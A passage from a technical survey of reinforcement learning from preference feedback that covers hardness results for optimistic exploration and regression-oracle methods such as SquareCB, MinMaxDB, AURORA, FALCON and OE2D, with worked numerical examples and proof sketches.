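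A world consistent with the learner's data can give a return of 1 only if every clause has an action whose three end states are all worth 1. Since the two end states of a variable cannot both be worth 1, these values give a solution to the puzzle. An optimistic learner therefore has to determine whether such a world exists, which can be as hard as solving any satisfiability puzzle.

Adding the RL oracle from the earlier table would not help, because it too runs in polynomial time when the states are few enough to list. The theorem applies only to OLIVE, and other algorithms, including optimistic ones, learn such small problems efficiently. The proof also assumes that OLIVE breaks ties in the least convenient way, which its specification allows. The outcome-based algorithm of Chen, Jia and colleagues uses a similar joint search over values and rewards, but the theorem does not cover it.

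Separating the two searches can make the problem tractable again. VALOR, an algorithm by Dann and colleagues, does this for environments where the current hidden state and action determine the next hidden state. With ten hidden states at each step, ten steps, two actions and a tolerance of 0.1, it needs on the order of 10,000 calls to the policy oracle, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proven bound on the number of episodes is far less practical, at around 2 × 10^16 before a further factor for the size of the classes.

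Separation does not work for every design. A natural alternative fits values backwards from the last step and then chooses actions by those values. Dann and colleagues construct a ten-step problem with two states per step in which small errors at the end double at each earlier step. With fewer than about 3.3 million samples from each state, this method has at least a 25% chance of ending 0.1 below the best possible return.

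### When every algorithm is slow

A computational-statistical gap exists when a modest amount of data is enough to determine the answer but no fast algorithm can find it. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) proved the first such gap for reinforcement learning with linear function approximation. The paper assumes that each action has a fixed result, that the learner has only two or three actions, and that the best achievable future reward is linear in d known features, both for states and for state-action pairs. Earlier work had shown that the number of samples needed is polynomial in d, regardless of the number of states. The paper proves that no randomized algorithm can reliably find a policy within 1/4 of the best in polynomial time, unless NP = RP. Few experts expect NP = RP to hold, since it would give fast randomized algorithms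 for all the satisfiability puzzles above.

The construction also starts from a satisfiability problem. Each state assigns true or false to every variable. The learner sees a clause that the assignment violates and chooses which of the clause's three variables to flip. At least one flip moves the assignment closer to the solution, and reaching the solution earns a large reward. A learner that reliably found a good policy would therefore solve the problem.

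*Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) strengthens the lower bound, making it exponential in the number of features and the number of steps. The result relies on a stronger assumption, that even randomized algorithms need exponential time to solve satisfiability problems.

These results concern numerical rewards, but learning from comparisons cannot make such tasks easier. When total rewards lie between 0 and 1, a learner that sees them can simulate comparisons by letting the first trajectory win with probability (1 + r₁ − r₂)/2, where r₁ and r₂ are the two totals. A fast algorithm for learning these tasks from such comparisons would therefore also be a fast algorithm for learning them from rewards. Deterministic dynamics simplify one step of the outcome-based algorithm but do not suffice for fast learning. Lower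 bounds on the number of calls to a language model, discussed later, rest on different assumptions.

### When nobody has a method or a proof

For most nonlinear reward classes, researchers have neither found a fast method for the optimistic step nor proved that none exists. No fast method can work for every class unless P = NP, because it would have to solve the linear case, which is NP-hard. A particular nonlinear class could be easier or harder than the linear case. For neural networks, even fitting the data is hard in the worst case.

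Kane and colleagues settled a prominent open problem of this kind in the negative, but the answer was positive for linear rewards with an ellipsoidal set of actions. Researchers had proposed a method for that case in 2016 without proving how fast it ran, and Zhang, Hadiji and Combes gave two provably fast algorithms in 2025. The faster one, MaxNorm, takes roughly d³ operations and solved problems with more than 1,000 dimensions on a laptop. The commercial solver Gurobi failed to find good solutions to the same kind of problem even in three dimensions, so the gain came from exploiting the shape of the set. Whether similar methods exist for non-ellipsoidal confidence sets, which nonlinear classes generally produce, remains open.

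### Enumeration, relaxation and typical cases

The simplest way to avoid the hardness is to choose among few actions, as many learners already do. If a language model generates 16 candidate answers to a prompt, there are only 120 pairs. With 4,096 features, computing the norm for every pair takes about 2 billion multiplications, less than a second on a modern graphics processor. This makes optimism practical for linear rewards, although the learner can choose only among answers that the model generated.

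For nonlinear classes, the learner can list the pairs, but it still has to compute the width of the confidence set at each one, as PbOP does in line 6. With a neural network and a short list of answers, this search over rewards is the hard part, whereas in the linear case it was easy and the search over policies was hard.

When there are too many policies to list, the learner can enlarge the confidence set to a shape that is easier to search. *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) describes the standard relaxation for linear problems, which replaces the ellipsoid with a polytope that contains it and has only 2d corners. In the bonus, this replaces the Euclidean length of the vector v = V^(−1/2)z with √d times its largest coordinate in absolute value. The learner stays optimistic because the new bonus is never smaller than the old one, and the new bonus is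 at most √d times as large.

Each corner of the polytope is one fixed reward function, so the learner can solve an ordinary planning problem for each corner and keep the policy with the highest value. For the 30 decisions, this takes 60 problems with 30 comparisons each, or 1,800 comparisons, instead of a search over a billion policies. In the three-decision example, the relaxed bonus is 2.19 for the mixed policies, 34% above the exact bonus, and stays at 0.35 for the other two policies.

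A larger bonus causes more exploration than necessary. It raises a regret bound of order d√T to d^(3/2)√T, which has the same dependence on d as the bound for Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' randomized algorithm. With 30 features, the guarantee then requires up to 30 times as many comparisons for the same average regret. This may be acceptable for a small linear problem when labels are cheap.

A neural network's confidence set has no known equivalent of the 2d corners. A developer could freeze the network and relearn only its final layer, which is linear. If that layer receives 4,096 features, the relaxation requires 8,192 planning problems per round, each of which is a full training run if PPO is the planner. The regret bound grows by a factor of up to 64 and holds only if the true reward is linear in the frozen features. If the developer instead treated a network with a billion weights as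 approximately linear in all of them, the relaxation would require 2 billion planning problems per round, and the regret bound would grow by a factor of up to about 32,000.

The instances used in hardness proofs may also be rare in practice, since users' preferences are not expected to encode satisfiability problems. If V is diagonal, the 30 decisions are no longer coupled and the learner can make each one separately. Zhang, Hadiji and Combes also ran an optimistic algorithm on simulated linear problems and found that the matrices it produced had a simple structure, with one direction dominating the rest as the estimate settled. But they used a ball as the action set, for which their methods are provably fast, so the runs provide little evidence about action sets that make the problem hard.

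A heuristic that usually finds good solutions may be useful, but the regret bound does not apply to it, because the bound requires near-exact maximization in every round. For nonlinear classes, the argument from typical cases gives developers a reason to try gradient-based search, but it does not guarantee that the search will explore enough. A guarantee requires an explicit assumption that excludes the hard instances. Kane and colleagues suggest one candidate, a minimum gap in value between the best action and the alternatives.

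## Replacing the confidence set with online regression

A learner that predicts well may not need a confidence set. It can predict how each pair of actions would compare, then choose an action at random, giving lower probability to actions that look worse. This rule uses only the predictions, so the learner doesn't have to track which other functions still fit the data. Some predictions will be wrong, but an online regression oracle has a known limit on its total squared error. The rule explores just enough that any error leading to a much worse choice counts toward that limit.

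### Inverse-gap weighting

Foster and Rakhlin (2020) developed this approach in *Beyond UCB* for bandits with scores. Their algorithm, SquareCB, uses the oracle to predict the reward of each of the K actions. An action whose predicted reward is g below the highest gets probability 1/(K + γg), and the action with the highest prediction gets the remaining probability. A larger γ shifts more probability to the action with the highest prediction. Abe and Long had used this rule for linear rewards in 1999, and Foster and Rakhlin showed that it works with any online regression oracle.

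Suppose the oracle predicts rewards of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 for responses A, B and C, and γ is 100. SquareCB shows B with probability 1/23 (4.3%), C with probability 1/53 (1.9%), and A the rest of the time. If the predictions are right, exploring B reduces expected reward by 0.043 × 0.2 per round, and exploring C reduces it by 0.019 × 0.5. Both losses are just under 1/γ = 0.01 because the rule shows a response less often the further its predicted reward is below the best.

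Suppose C's true reward is 0.9. The learner loses about 0.11 per round by mostly showing A. Each time it shows C, the oracle makes a squared error of 0.36, which adds about 0.007 per round on average. If the total squared error is limited to 40, the mistake can last about 5,900 rounds on average. The learner never has to work out which other functions are still plausible.

With probability at least 1 − δ, SquareCB's regret over T rounds is at most

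4√(K·T·Reg) + 8√(K·T·log(2/δ)).

Here Reg bounds how much the oracle's total squared error can exceed that of the best function in the class. Under realizability, it also bounds the total squared distance between the predictions and the truth.

This bound does not depend on the eluder dimension. Foster and Rakhlin note that this dimension is known to be small for few settings beyond linear functions, generalized linear functions and problems with few distinct inputs. Without such structure, an optimistic algorithm can have regret proportional to the number of functions in the class. SquareCB's regret grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number, and the logarithm is about 14 for a million functions. But its regret also grows with √K, so the method suits problems with a rich class and few actions.

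### MinMaxDB

When comparisons do not come from a reward, there is no gap to put into the formula. Saha and Krishnamurthy's algorithm, MinMaxDB, replaces the formula with a small convex program. With it, they settled the realizable case of a question Dudík and colleagues had left open in 2015, whether a learner with comparison feedback can be both oracle-efficient and statistically optimal.

MinMaxDB works with advantages on the earlier scale from −1 to 1, where a 70% chance of winning is an advantage of 0.4. In each round, Saha and Krishnamurthy's algorithm takes these steps:

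1. It sees the context and asks the oracle for the predicted advantage Ŷ[i,b] of action i over action b, once for each pair. It fills in the other half of the K×K matrix with Ŷ[b,i] = −Ŷ[i,b] and puts zeros on the diagonal.
2. It finds a probability distribution p over the actions that satisfies, for every action i,

   Σ_b Ŷ[i,b]·p[b] + 2/(γ·p[i]) ≤ 5K/γ.

3. It draws two actions independently from p and shows them to the user.
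4. It gives the oracle the context, the pair and the verdict, coded as 1 or −1.

The first term in the constraint is an opponent's predicted advantage from replying to p with action i. The second term is large when p rarely plays i, so p can play i rarely only if i is a poor reply to p. As γ grows, the right-hand side approaches zero, and p approaches a von Neumann winner of the predicted matrix. If the oracle correctly predicts the cyclic population described earlier, drawing each response with probability 1/3 satisfies the constraints at every allowed γ.

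With two actions and a predicted advantage of 0.4 for A over B, the constraints give these values:

| γ | p(A), p(B) | Left side for A | Left side for B | Limit 5K/γ | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.205 | 0.18 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 200 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.0925 | −0.27 | 0.05 | No |
| 200 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.0305 | −0.18 | 0.05 | Yes |

At γ = 200, drawing B a fifth of the time is too often, because an opponent who always replied with A would have a predicted gain of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Many distributions are feasible at each γ. The probability of B can range from about 12% to 61% at γ = 20, and from about 2.3% to 9.7% at γ = 200. Any of these distributions satisfies the theorem, so MinMaxDB does not have to find the best one.

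The program is convex, and its size depends only on K. The solver can be slightly inexact, because extra slack of order K/γ on the right-hand side changes the regret bound only by a constant factor. This slack has to shrink like 1/√T, as does the tolerance in the optimistic step, but standard convex solvers easily reach this precision.

### Why a suitable distribution always exists

The K constraints are in tension, since raising the probability of one action lowers that of another. A single p can still satisfy all of them because Ŷ is skew-symmetric, meaning that the advantage of A over B is minus that of B over A.

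To see why, let an opponent choose weights q for the K constraints, with the weights adding up to one. By the minimax theorem of game theory, one p satisfies every constraint if, for each q, some p satisfies the weighted average of the constraints. The second condition is easier to meet because the learner may look at q before choosing p, and it can simply copy q. The first term then averages to

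Σ_i Σ_b q[i]·Ŷ[i,b]·q[b] = 0,

because the entry for A against B cancels the entry for B against A, and so on for every pair. The second term averages to (2/γ)·Σ_i q[i]/q[i] = 2K/γ, which is well within the limit of 5K/γ.

The proof needs most of the remaining slack because q may give some constraint zero weight, and using q unchanged would then mean dividing by zero. Saha and Krishnamurthy therefore let the learner sample from q with probability 1 − K/γ and choose uniformly otherwise. This raises the first term to at most K/γ and keeps the second below 4K/γ, provided that the uniform share is at most one half (γ ≥ 2K). The two terms then sum to at most 5K/γ.

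Without skew-symmetry the argument fails. If an oracle predicted an advantage of 0.4 for A over B and also for B over A, no p could satisfy both constraints at γ = 200, because the first terms alone would add up to 0.4 while the two limits add up to 0.1. A neural network that scores ordered pairs can easily produce such inconsistent predictions, so MinMaxDB queries the oracle once per pair and derives the reverse prediction from the result.

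### From prediction error to regret

Let P be the true matrix of advantages in some round and q the opponent's best reply to p. Since MinMaxDB draws both actions from p, its best-response regret in that round is

R = Σ_i Σ_b q[i]·P[i,b]·p[b].

Multiplying constraint i by q[i] and adding up over i limits what this reply would gain if the predictions were correct:

Σ_i Σ_b q[i]·Ŷ[i,b]·p[b] ≤ 5K/γ − (2/γ)·Σ_i q[i]/p[i].

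The rest of the regret comes from prediction error. Let e[i] = Σ_b (P[i,b] − Ŷ[i,b])·p[b] be the average error about action i, so that this part equals Σ_i q[i]·e[i]. The inequality xy ≤ x² + y²/4 splits each term in two:

q[i]·e[i] ≤ q[i]²/(γ·p[i]) + (γ/4)·p[i]·e[i]².

Since q[i]² is at most q[i], the subtracted sum in the previous inequality more than cancels the first part. An error about an action that p rarely plays could otherwise be very costly, and the term 2/(γ·p[i]) is in the program to prevent this. For the second part, the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, which gives the per-round inequality

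R ≤ 5K/γ + (γ/4)·Σ_i Σ_b p[i]·p[b]·(P[i,b] − Ŷ[i,b])².

The double sum is the oracle's expected squared error on the pair that the learner shows. Over T rounds these errors add up to at most Reg, so the expected total regret is at most 5KT/γ + γ·Reg/4. Setting γ = √(20·K·T/Reg) makes the two terms equal and gives

regret ≤ √(5·K·T·Reg).

The condition γ ≥ 2K holds whenever T is at least 4·K·Reg. Saha and Krishnamurthy obtain the constant √5 with a longer proof. The short proof in their appendix splits the error term less favourably and gives √10 instead.

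With K = 10, T = 100,000 and Reg = 40, γ is about 707 and the bound is about 14,100, or 0.14 per round. At that average, the best reply to the learner wins about 57% of the time. An average of 0.1 requires 200,000 comparisons, and an average of 0.01 requires 20 million.

No step of the proof relates one round to another, so the per-round inequality would hold even if the true matrix changed arbitrarily between rounds. Only the oracle has to generalize from past contexts to new ones. Its guarantee must hold for whatever pairs the learner shows, and these depend on the oracle's earlier predictions, so the theorem requires an online oracle rather than a batch-trained one.

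### How much regression error each class allows

The oracle determines both the regret bound and most of the running time. Saha and Krishnamurthy list several options, shown here without constants:

| Class | Oracle | Reg | Regret of MinMaxDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | Exponential weights | log N, for N functions | √(K·T·log N) |
| Linear in d features | Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster, a form of ridge regression | d·log(T/d) | √(d·K·T·log(T/d)) |
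| Linear, any number of features | Online gradient descent | √T | √K·T^(3/4) |
| Sigmoid of a linear function | Second-order GLMtron | κ²·d·log T | κ·√(d·K·T·log T) |

Exponential weights, in the first row, has the broadest guarantee and the slowest oracle. It gives each function a weight that shrinks as the function's errors accumulate, and combines all the functions' predictions using these weights. With the constant included, Reg is at most 2·log N, so the value of 40 in the example corresponds to about 485 million functions. The oracle must update 485 million weights in every round, and a neural network's class is much larger. MinMaxDB thus moves the computational difficulty into the oracle, where fast solutions exist for linear classes.

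For richer classes, *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (2026) suggests a neural network trained by online gradient descent, but the regret bound then depends on the prediction error the network actually achieves. Even with a perfect oracle, such classes can take many rounds to learn. Foster and Rakhlin show that for neural networks with suitably bounded weights, the best possible regret with scores is of order T^(3/4), so halving the average regret takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many at the √T rate.

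The link constant κ does not appear in the first row, where both the predictions and the regret are in units of preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best response has an advantage of 2σ(x) − 1 over a response whose reward is x lower. For reward differences up to 10, x is at most about ten times this advantage, so the bound of 0.14 per round limits the average shortfall in reward to about 1.4. The last row does depend on κ, which is about 22,000 for the same range, because the fast oracle's error grows with κ. A simpler version of GLMtron avoids κ but has Reg of order √T and thus regret of order T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, its bound is still smaller than the last row's at this κ until T exceeds 10^17.

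If every round has the same context, MinMaxDB uses more comparisons than necessary. For a class that covers all K×K preference matrices, the logarithm of the class size is of order K², which makes the regret √(K³T), up to logarithmic factors. The optimal rate is √(KT). With ten actions, the extra factor of K means up to 100 times as many comparisons for the same average regret. Methods that achieve the optimal rate include sparring, which runs two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm that each choose one action and treat a win as a reward. Saha and Krishnamurthy doubt that these methods lead to efficient algorithms when contexts vary.

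For linear preference functions, they also describe an optimistic algorithm with regret of order d√T, in which K appears only inside a logarithm. Regression has the smaller bound when there are fewer actions than features, and the optimistic algorithm does when there are more. With 4,096 features and 16 candidate answers, the factor multiplying √T is √(dK) = 256 for regression and d = 4,096 for the optimistic algorithm, so regression's bound is 16 times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithms.

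### When K counts every possible text

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can generate about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. MinMaxDB would need a prediction for every pair of responses, and its theorem applies only after 4·K·Reg rounds.

One remedy is again to have the model generate a short list of candidates. *AERO* (2026) treats language model training as a contextual dueling bandit with a limited number of queries, and its learner picks pairs from such a list. MinMaxDB could do the same. The per-round inequality would still hold, because it holds for any context and the list can be treated as part of the context. With 16 candidates and the other figures unchanged, the bound is about 0.18 per round. But the opponent can then choose only responses on the list, so the learner can have zero regret even if every candidate is poor.

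A better analysis alone cannot remove the factor √K. When K actions have nothing in common, an oracle can achieve Reg = log K, yet no learner can keep its regret below order √(KT). Foster and Rakhlin conclude that any method that works with every oracle must have a factor of about √K in its regret. Avoiding this factor requires structure among the actions or a weaker benchmark.

Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, develops both options for bandits with scores. In one setting, rewards are linear in known features of the actions. In the other, the actions have no structure, and the learner competes with a smoothed benchmark, a randomized choice that must spread its probability over a large enough share of the actions. Neither the regret bounds nor the running times depend on the number of actions, and Zhu tested the algorithms on datasets with millions of actions. The smoothed benchmark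 is a significant limitation for text because good answers may make up a tiny share of all possible strings.

Another kind of structure arises when an action consists of parts. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Contextual Combinatorial Semi-bandits with General Function Approximation*, study a learner that picks up to m items from a set of A. Their algorithm, SquareCB.Comb, chooses the probability p[a] of including each item by maximizing

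Σ_a p[a]·f̂(a) + (1/γ)·Σ_a log p[a],

where f̂ is the predicted reward. The logarithm keeps every probability above zero, much as the term 2/(γ·p[i]) does in MinMaxDB. The regret is of order √(m·A·T·log N), and the algorithm is efficient if the learner can quickly find the best combination for known rewards.

The 30 yes-or-no decisions from the previous section fit this form, with A = 60 options and m = 30 choices. The factor under the square root is 1,800, while treating each of the 2^30 combinations as a separate action would make it over a billion. But SquareCB.Comb needs a separate score for every item it picks, which a single comparison between two whole explanations does not provide.

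Zhang and colleagues make the opposite trade. Their bound depends on the complexity of the reward class and not on K, but their algorithm brings back the confidence set. It chooses the first action a greedily, using the best-fitting reward function r̂. For the second, it searches jointly over all actions b and all surviving reward functions r for the largest value of

2r(b) − r̂(b) − 2r(a).

This favours an action that has a high estimated reward under r̂ and whose reward gap to the first action is still uncertain. For a neural network, finding such an action is the kind of search that the regression approach avoids.

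### Asking only when the answer could matter

MinMaxDB requires a preference label from the user in every round, even when the best action is already clear. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) try to avoid these unnecessary labels in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*. Their algorithm, AURORA, assumes that preferences are transitive, so that every context has a best action. This assumption excludes the cyclic population.

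AURORA keeps a version space of all functions that stay close to the oracle's past predictions on the queried pairs. For each new context, it lists every action that at least one of these functions ranks first. If the list has only one action, AURORA shows that action twice and makes no query. Otherwise, it draws both actions from the list and queries the preference between them. At first it draws uniformly. Once the estimated regret from these query rounds reaches order √T, it switches to MinMaxDB's convex program, restricted to the list. When the preferences come from a reward function, SquareCB's formula can replace the program.

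Let Δ be the smallest advantage of the best action over any other, d the eluder dimension, and β the threshold that defines the version space. Up to logarithmic factors, AURORA's regret is at most the smaller of √(K·T·β) and K²β²d/Δ. The number of queries is at most the smaller of T and K³β³d²/Δ². For fixed Δ and d, both eventually grow only logarithmically with T.

The query savings depend on one action being clearly best. Sekhari and colleagues prove that any learner with worst-case regret of order √(KT) must make on the order of T queries in some problems where Δ = √(K/T). With ten actions and 100,000 rounds, this Δ is 0.01, so the best action wins only 50.5% of its comparisons with the runner-up. The theorem's constants are also large. With squared loss, a million rounds and δ = 0.05, β is above 700. Ruling out a function that misestimates a pair's advantage by 0.4 then takes more than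 4,000 queries of that pair.

AURORA also loses much of the computational gain, because it must search the function class both to find every action that some surviving function ranks first and to measure how far these functions disagree. Sekhari and colleagues leave practical implementations to future work. *AERO* trains several reward models independently on the labelled comparisons and uses their disagreement to save queries. Comparing a few trained models is easier, but they are not guaranteed to disagree whenever they are wrong, so AURORA's bounds do not carry over.

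For tasks with many steps, Sekhari and colleagues run one copy of AURORA per step. An expert compares two possible actions by how well things would go if the expert took over afterwards. Over H steps, the regret measured against the expert is at most H times the one-step bound, minus a term that reflects how much the expert's own choices could be improved. The learner can therefore outperform the expert. It never has to plan over whole trajectories, because it is measured against the expert rather than the best possible policy and gets feedback on individual actions.

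### Use with scores and the demand for an online oracle

Regression-based exploration has a longer practical record when feedback comes as scores rather than comparisons. *Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual Bandits* (2026) explains that Vowpal Wabbit, an open-source learning library, runs all its regression-based bandit algorithms on an online regressor, including those designed for a batch-trained one. The paper also describes earlier experiments across a wide range of settings, in which FastCB, a relative of SquareCB, ranked first when trained with logistic loss. SquareCB ranked second with logistic loss and third with squared loss. These results support the exploration rule, but a learner that receives comparisons gets only one bit per round and has to predict a whole matrix.

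Two papers also adapt the method to complications that arise with human feedback, though both assume that the feedback is a score. For delayed feedback, *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2025) keeps the main term √(K·T·Reg) and adds a separate term for the delays, provided that the feedback arrives in order and the oracle's predictions do not change too abruptly. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* predicts costs as well as rewards to handle limits on what the learner may spend.

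The online oracle remains the most demanding requirement. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Saha and Schapire, 2025) calls such oracles computationally infeasible for complex function classes and instead uses a batch-trained regressor for comparisons. For bandits with scores, *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) notes that earlier guarantees for batch-trained oracles required contexts to be drawn independently from a single distribution, an assumption SquareCB does not need.

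## Weaker requirements: offline regression, likelihood estimates and standard RL solvers

An online regression oracle has to predict well even if an adversary picks each example after seeing the oracle's earlier predictions. Ordinary model fitting does not guarantee this. Suppose there are a million prompts with two responses each, A and B, and users always prefer A. The class contains the true function and, for each prompt, a function that is wrong about only that prompt. A learner that picks any function consistent with the past verdicts may pick one that is wrong about a prompt it has not seen yet. An adversary who knows the learner's pick can then show it that prompt. The verdict rules out only that function, so the learner can be wrong a million times in a row.

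If the prompts arrive independently and uniformly at random, the same learner's expected number of errors over a million rounds is at most one, because its pick is wrong on at most one prompt in a million. Exponential weights, the slow online method described earlier, keeps its total squared error below 28 in both cases.

An online oracle can always replace an offline one. A developer runs it through a batch of independent examples and averages the predictors it used. Under realizability, the expected squared error of this average is at most Reg divided by the number of examples. The reverse conversion fails in general. A 2016 theorem by Hazan and Koren, cited by Simchi-Levi and Xu, rules out any generic efficient method for turning an offline optimizer into a learner for fully adversarial sequences. For classes without a fast online learner, the usual workaround is to assume independent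 contexts. Even then, a bandit learner's data are not all independent, because its actions depend on earlier observations.

### Twenty fits instead of a million

Simchi-Levi and Xu's algorithm for scores, FALCON, deals with this dependence by rarely changing its mind:

1. It divides the rounds into epochs, each about as long as all the earlier ones together.
2. At the start of an epoch, it fits a reward function to all past actions and scores by least squares.
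3. For the rest of the epoch, it applies SquareCB's inverse-gap rule to this one function. The parameter γ stays fixed within an epoch and grows from one epoch to the next.

The rule is fixed during each epoch, so independent contexts produce independent examples and offline guarantees apply. A million rounds take about 20 fits. If the learner knows T in advance, it can use longer epochs and refit only after about 2,000, 63,000, 356,000 and 843,000 rounds. In general, this schedule needs on the order of log log T fits. For a large reward model, each fit is an ordinary training run.

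An offline fit is accurate only on average over contexts. RegCB, an earlier method that built confidence bounds from such fits, could have regret proportional to T because its bounds needed accuracy at every context. FALCON needs only average accuracy, provided that the learner collects enough data on each action. In the earlier example with γ = 100, the inverse-gap rule showed A 93.8% of the time and C only 1.9%. Suppose the next fit has a mean squared error of 0.0001 on data collected this way. Its error on A is then at most about 0.01, but its error on C can reach √(0.0001/0.019), or about 0.07, because little of the data comes from C. That is still small compared with the 0.5 gap between the earlier predicted rewards of A and C, so if C is the best response, the new fit will reveal it.

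The data for each fit depend on the previous fit's predictions, so the proof has to track errors from one period to the next, which MinMaxDB's proof does not need to do. FALCON's regret is still of order √(K·T·log N) for N functions, which is optimal for a general finite class up to very small factors.

The constants in the theorem make FALCON explore heavily. With three responses, a million candidate functions and δ = 0.05, γ is only about 3 after 65,536 rounds. If the predicted rewards are then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, FALCON shows the response with the highest predicted reward only half of the time. γ takes about 67 million rounds to reach 100. A developer can raise γ sooner, but the theorem does not cover a faster schedule.

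### How independent the contexts must be

Real prompts are rarely independent draws from one distribution. Users ask about whatever is in the news, and in a conversation the next prompt depends on the last response. *Taming the Monster Every Context* partly addresses drift. If no prompt ever becomes more than A times as common as in some base distribution, the regret bound grows by a factor of A^(3/2). For A = 2, the learner needs about eight times as many rounds for the same average regret, and for A = 10 about a thousand times as many.

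*Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Banihashem and Hajiaghayi, 2026) allows an adversary to fix a different loss function for every round before play begins, but assumes that contexts are independent. The learner competes with the best of N policies and does not need realizability. It must be able to sample extra contexts, which it uses to add random noise to the policies' past scores. It then follows the policy with the best noisy score. Its regret is of order √(K·T·log(2N))·log(2KT), whereas earlier oracle-efficient bounds grew like T^(2/3).

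This settles the rate up to logarithmic factors, but the practical gain is less clear. With ten actions and a million policies, the new bound drops below the best earlier one only after about 80 billion rounds, ignoring constants. The oracle also has to find the exact optimum over the policy class, which is typically NP-hard.

The theorem does not apply to sparring, even though each of the two learners there faces rewards that change with its opponent. It assumes that the adversary fixes the losses in advance, but each learner's opponent reacts to the outcomes of earlier comparisons.

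### Offline regression with many actions

FALCON's regret, like MinMaxDB's, grows with √K. *Taming the Monster Every Context*, presented at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), generalizes FALCON to large action spaces with the same number of fits. Its algorithm, OE2D, replaces the inverse-gap formula with an explicit search for a distribution p over actions. The search uses a measure of how well data from p reveal the value of some other distribution λ:

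Coverage(p, λ) = max over f, f′ in F of (E_λ[f − f′])² / (ε + E_p[(f − f′)²]).

The measure is large if two functions nearly agree on the actions that p usually chooses but disagree about λ. For each context, OE2D picks the p that minimizes the largest value, over all λ in the benchmark, of

E_λ[f̂] − E_p[f̂] + Coverage(p, λ)/γ,

where f̂ is the latest fit. The difference between the first two terms penalizes p for choosing actions with low predicted rewards. The last term penalizes it for leaving good alternatives untested, and a distribution λ with a high predicted reward needs the best coverage.

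Computing this exactly brings back an old problem. For a general class, the maximum over f and f′ is non-concave, and finding it resembles the search for widths in PbOP. OE2D therefore accepts any upper bound on coverage that is easier to compute, and three such bounds give regret of order √(D·T·log N):

| Structure of the actions | D |
|---|---|
| K unrelated actions | K |
| Rewards linear in d known features of the prompt and response, with weights that may depend on the prompt in any way | d |
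| A smoothed benchmark, which gives each action at most 1/h times its probability under a base distribution | 1/h |

The linear case allows a neural network to compute the weights from the prompt, as long as the features of each prompt and response are known. If the reward is a sigmoid of the linear function, the regret bound gains a factor of κ.

Smoothing also makes more sense for text if the base distribution is a language model instead of the uniform distribution over all strings. With h = 0.01, the benchmark is then the average reward of the best 1% of the model's responses, and D is 100 regardless of how many strings exist. If the model is weak, this benchmark is easy to match, so the guarantee is less valuable.

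A weaker oracle does not make exploration easier. *Taming the Monster Every Context* proves that any distribution good enough for the offline method is also good enough for the online one, up to a small extra term. But the algorithm learns from scores, and extending it to RLHF remains an open problem.

### Offline fits for comparisons

An offline learner can fit preference probabilities to comparisons by least squares or maximum likelihood. If the comparisons are independent and the true function belongs to a finite class of N functions, the maximum-likelihood estimate has an expected squared error of order (log N)/n after n comparisons, the same rate as least squares. Under these assumptions, a likelihood oracle can serve as an offline regression oracle, and developers already fit reward models by likelihood.

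Saha and Schapire use offline oracles for contextual dueling bandits. In each round, their learner solves a regularized min-max problem to find a distribution over actions that no opponent could beat by much. According to *Taming the Monster Every Context*, a single constraint ensures that the distribution both does well under the current fit and explores enough for the next fit, much as in MinMaxDB.

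*Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for General Contextual Dueling Bandits*, a version of the same work by Saha and Schapire, gives a regret bound of order K√T for K actions, up to logarithmic factors. A learner that treated each of the K² pairs as a separate action in FALCON would have the same dependence on K. This dependence is √K times that of MinMaxDB, so with 16 candidate answers the weaker oracle may require up to 16 times as many comparisons for the same average regret. For continuous actions, the paper gives a bound of order √(dT), the first of its kind for contextual dueling bandits. In experiments, the algorithm had significantly lower regret than existing baselines.

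It is less clear how general these bounds are. The abstract describes general contextual dueling bandits, but Saha and Schapire's conference slides mark the results for both finite and continuous actions as holding for special classes. *Taming the Monster Every Context* describes the problem they solve as one with linear rewards. Some restriction is necessary, because if the class contained every function of the prompt and no prompt ever repeated, past comparisons would give no information about the next one and regret would grow in proportion to T. Most likely, the method accepts arbitrary preferences, including cycles, but reaches the stated rates only for classes that an oracle can fit quickly, with a linear structure when actions are continuous.

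The figure √(dT) probably also leaves out the oracle's error. For scores, the linear bound in *Taming the Monster Every Context* is √(d·T·log N), and log N is about d for a linear class, so the bound becomes d√T. Chen and colleagues proved that no algorithm can beat this rate for linear preferences. With 4,096 features, a regret of d√T is 64 times as large as √(dT), and reaching the same average regret takes about 4,000 times as many comparisons.

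### Estimated rewards for a standard RL solver

In tasks with many steps, the learner must also plan. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* leaves the planning to an existing RL algorithm, which learns from numerical rewards and never sees a comparison. A preference-to-reward interface (P2R) supplies the numbers:

1. It runs a random policy once and keeps the resulting trajectory as a fixed reference.
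2. When the RL algorithm needs the reward of a new trajectory, P2R checks whether all reward functions in its confidence set roughly agree on how much better that trajectory is than the reference. If they do, it returns this difference without asking anyone.
3. Otherwise, it collects m comparisons between the new trajectory and the reference, and returns the reward difference that best explains the share of wins.
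4. It discards reward functions that do not fit the estimates collected so far.

If C is the reference in the compound-interest example and A wins 88 of 100 comparisons against it, P2R applies the inverse sigmoid to 0.88 and estimates A's reward as about 2. All estimates are relative to C's reward, but this does not change which response is best.

The RL algorithm has to tolerate small errors in these numbers. If the reward at each of five steps is off by at most 0.01, the total for any policy is off by at most 0.05, so the policy with the highest estimated total is within 0.1 of the best. Wang, Liu and Jin show how to make any standard RL algorithm tolerate small errors, though the permitted error may be tiny for algorithms that need many samples.

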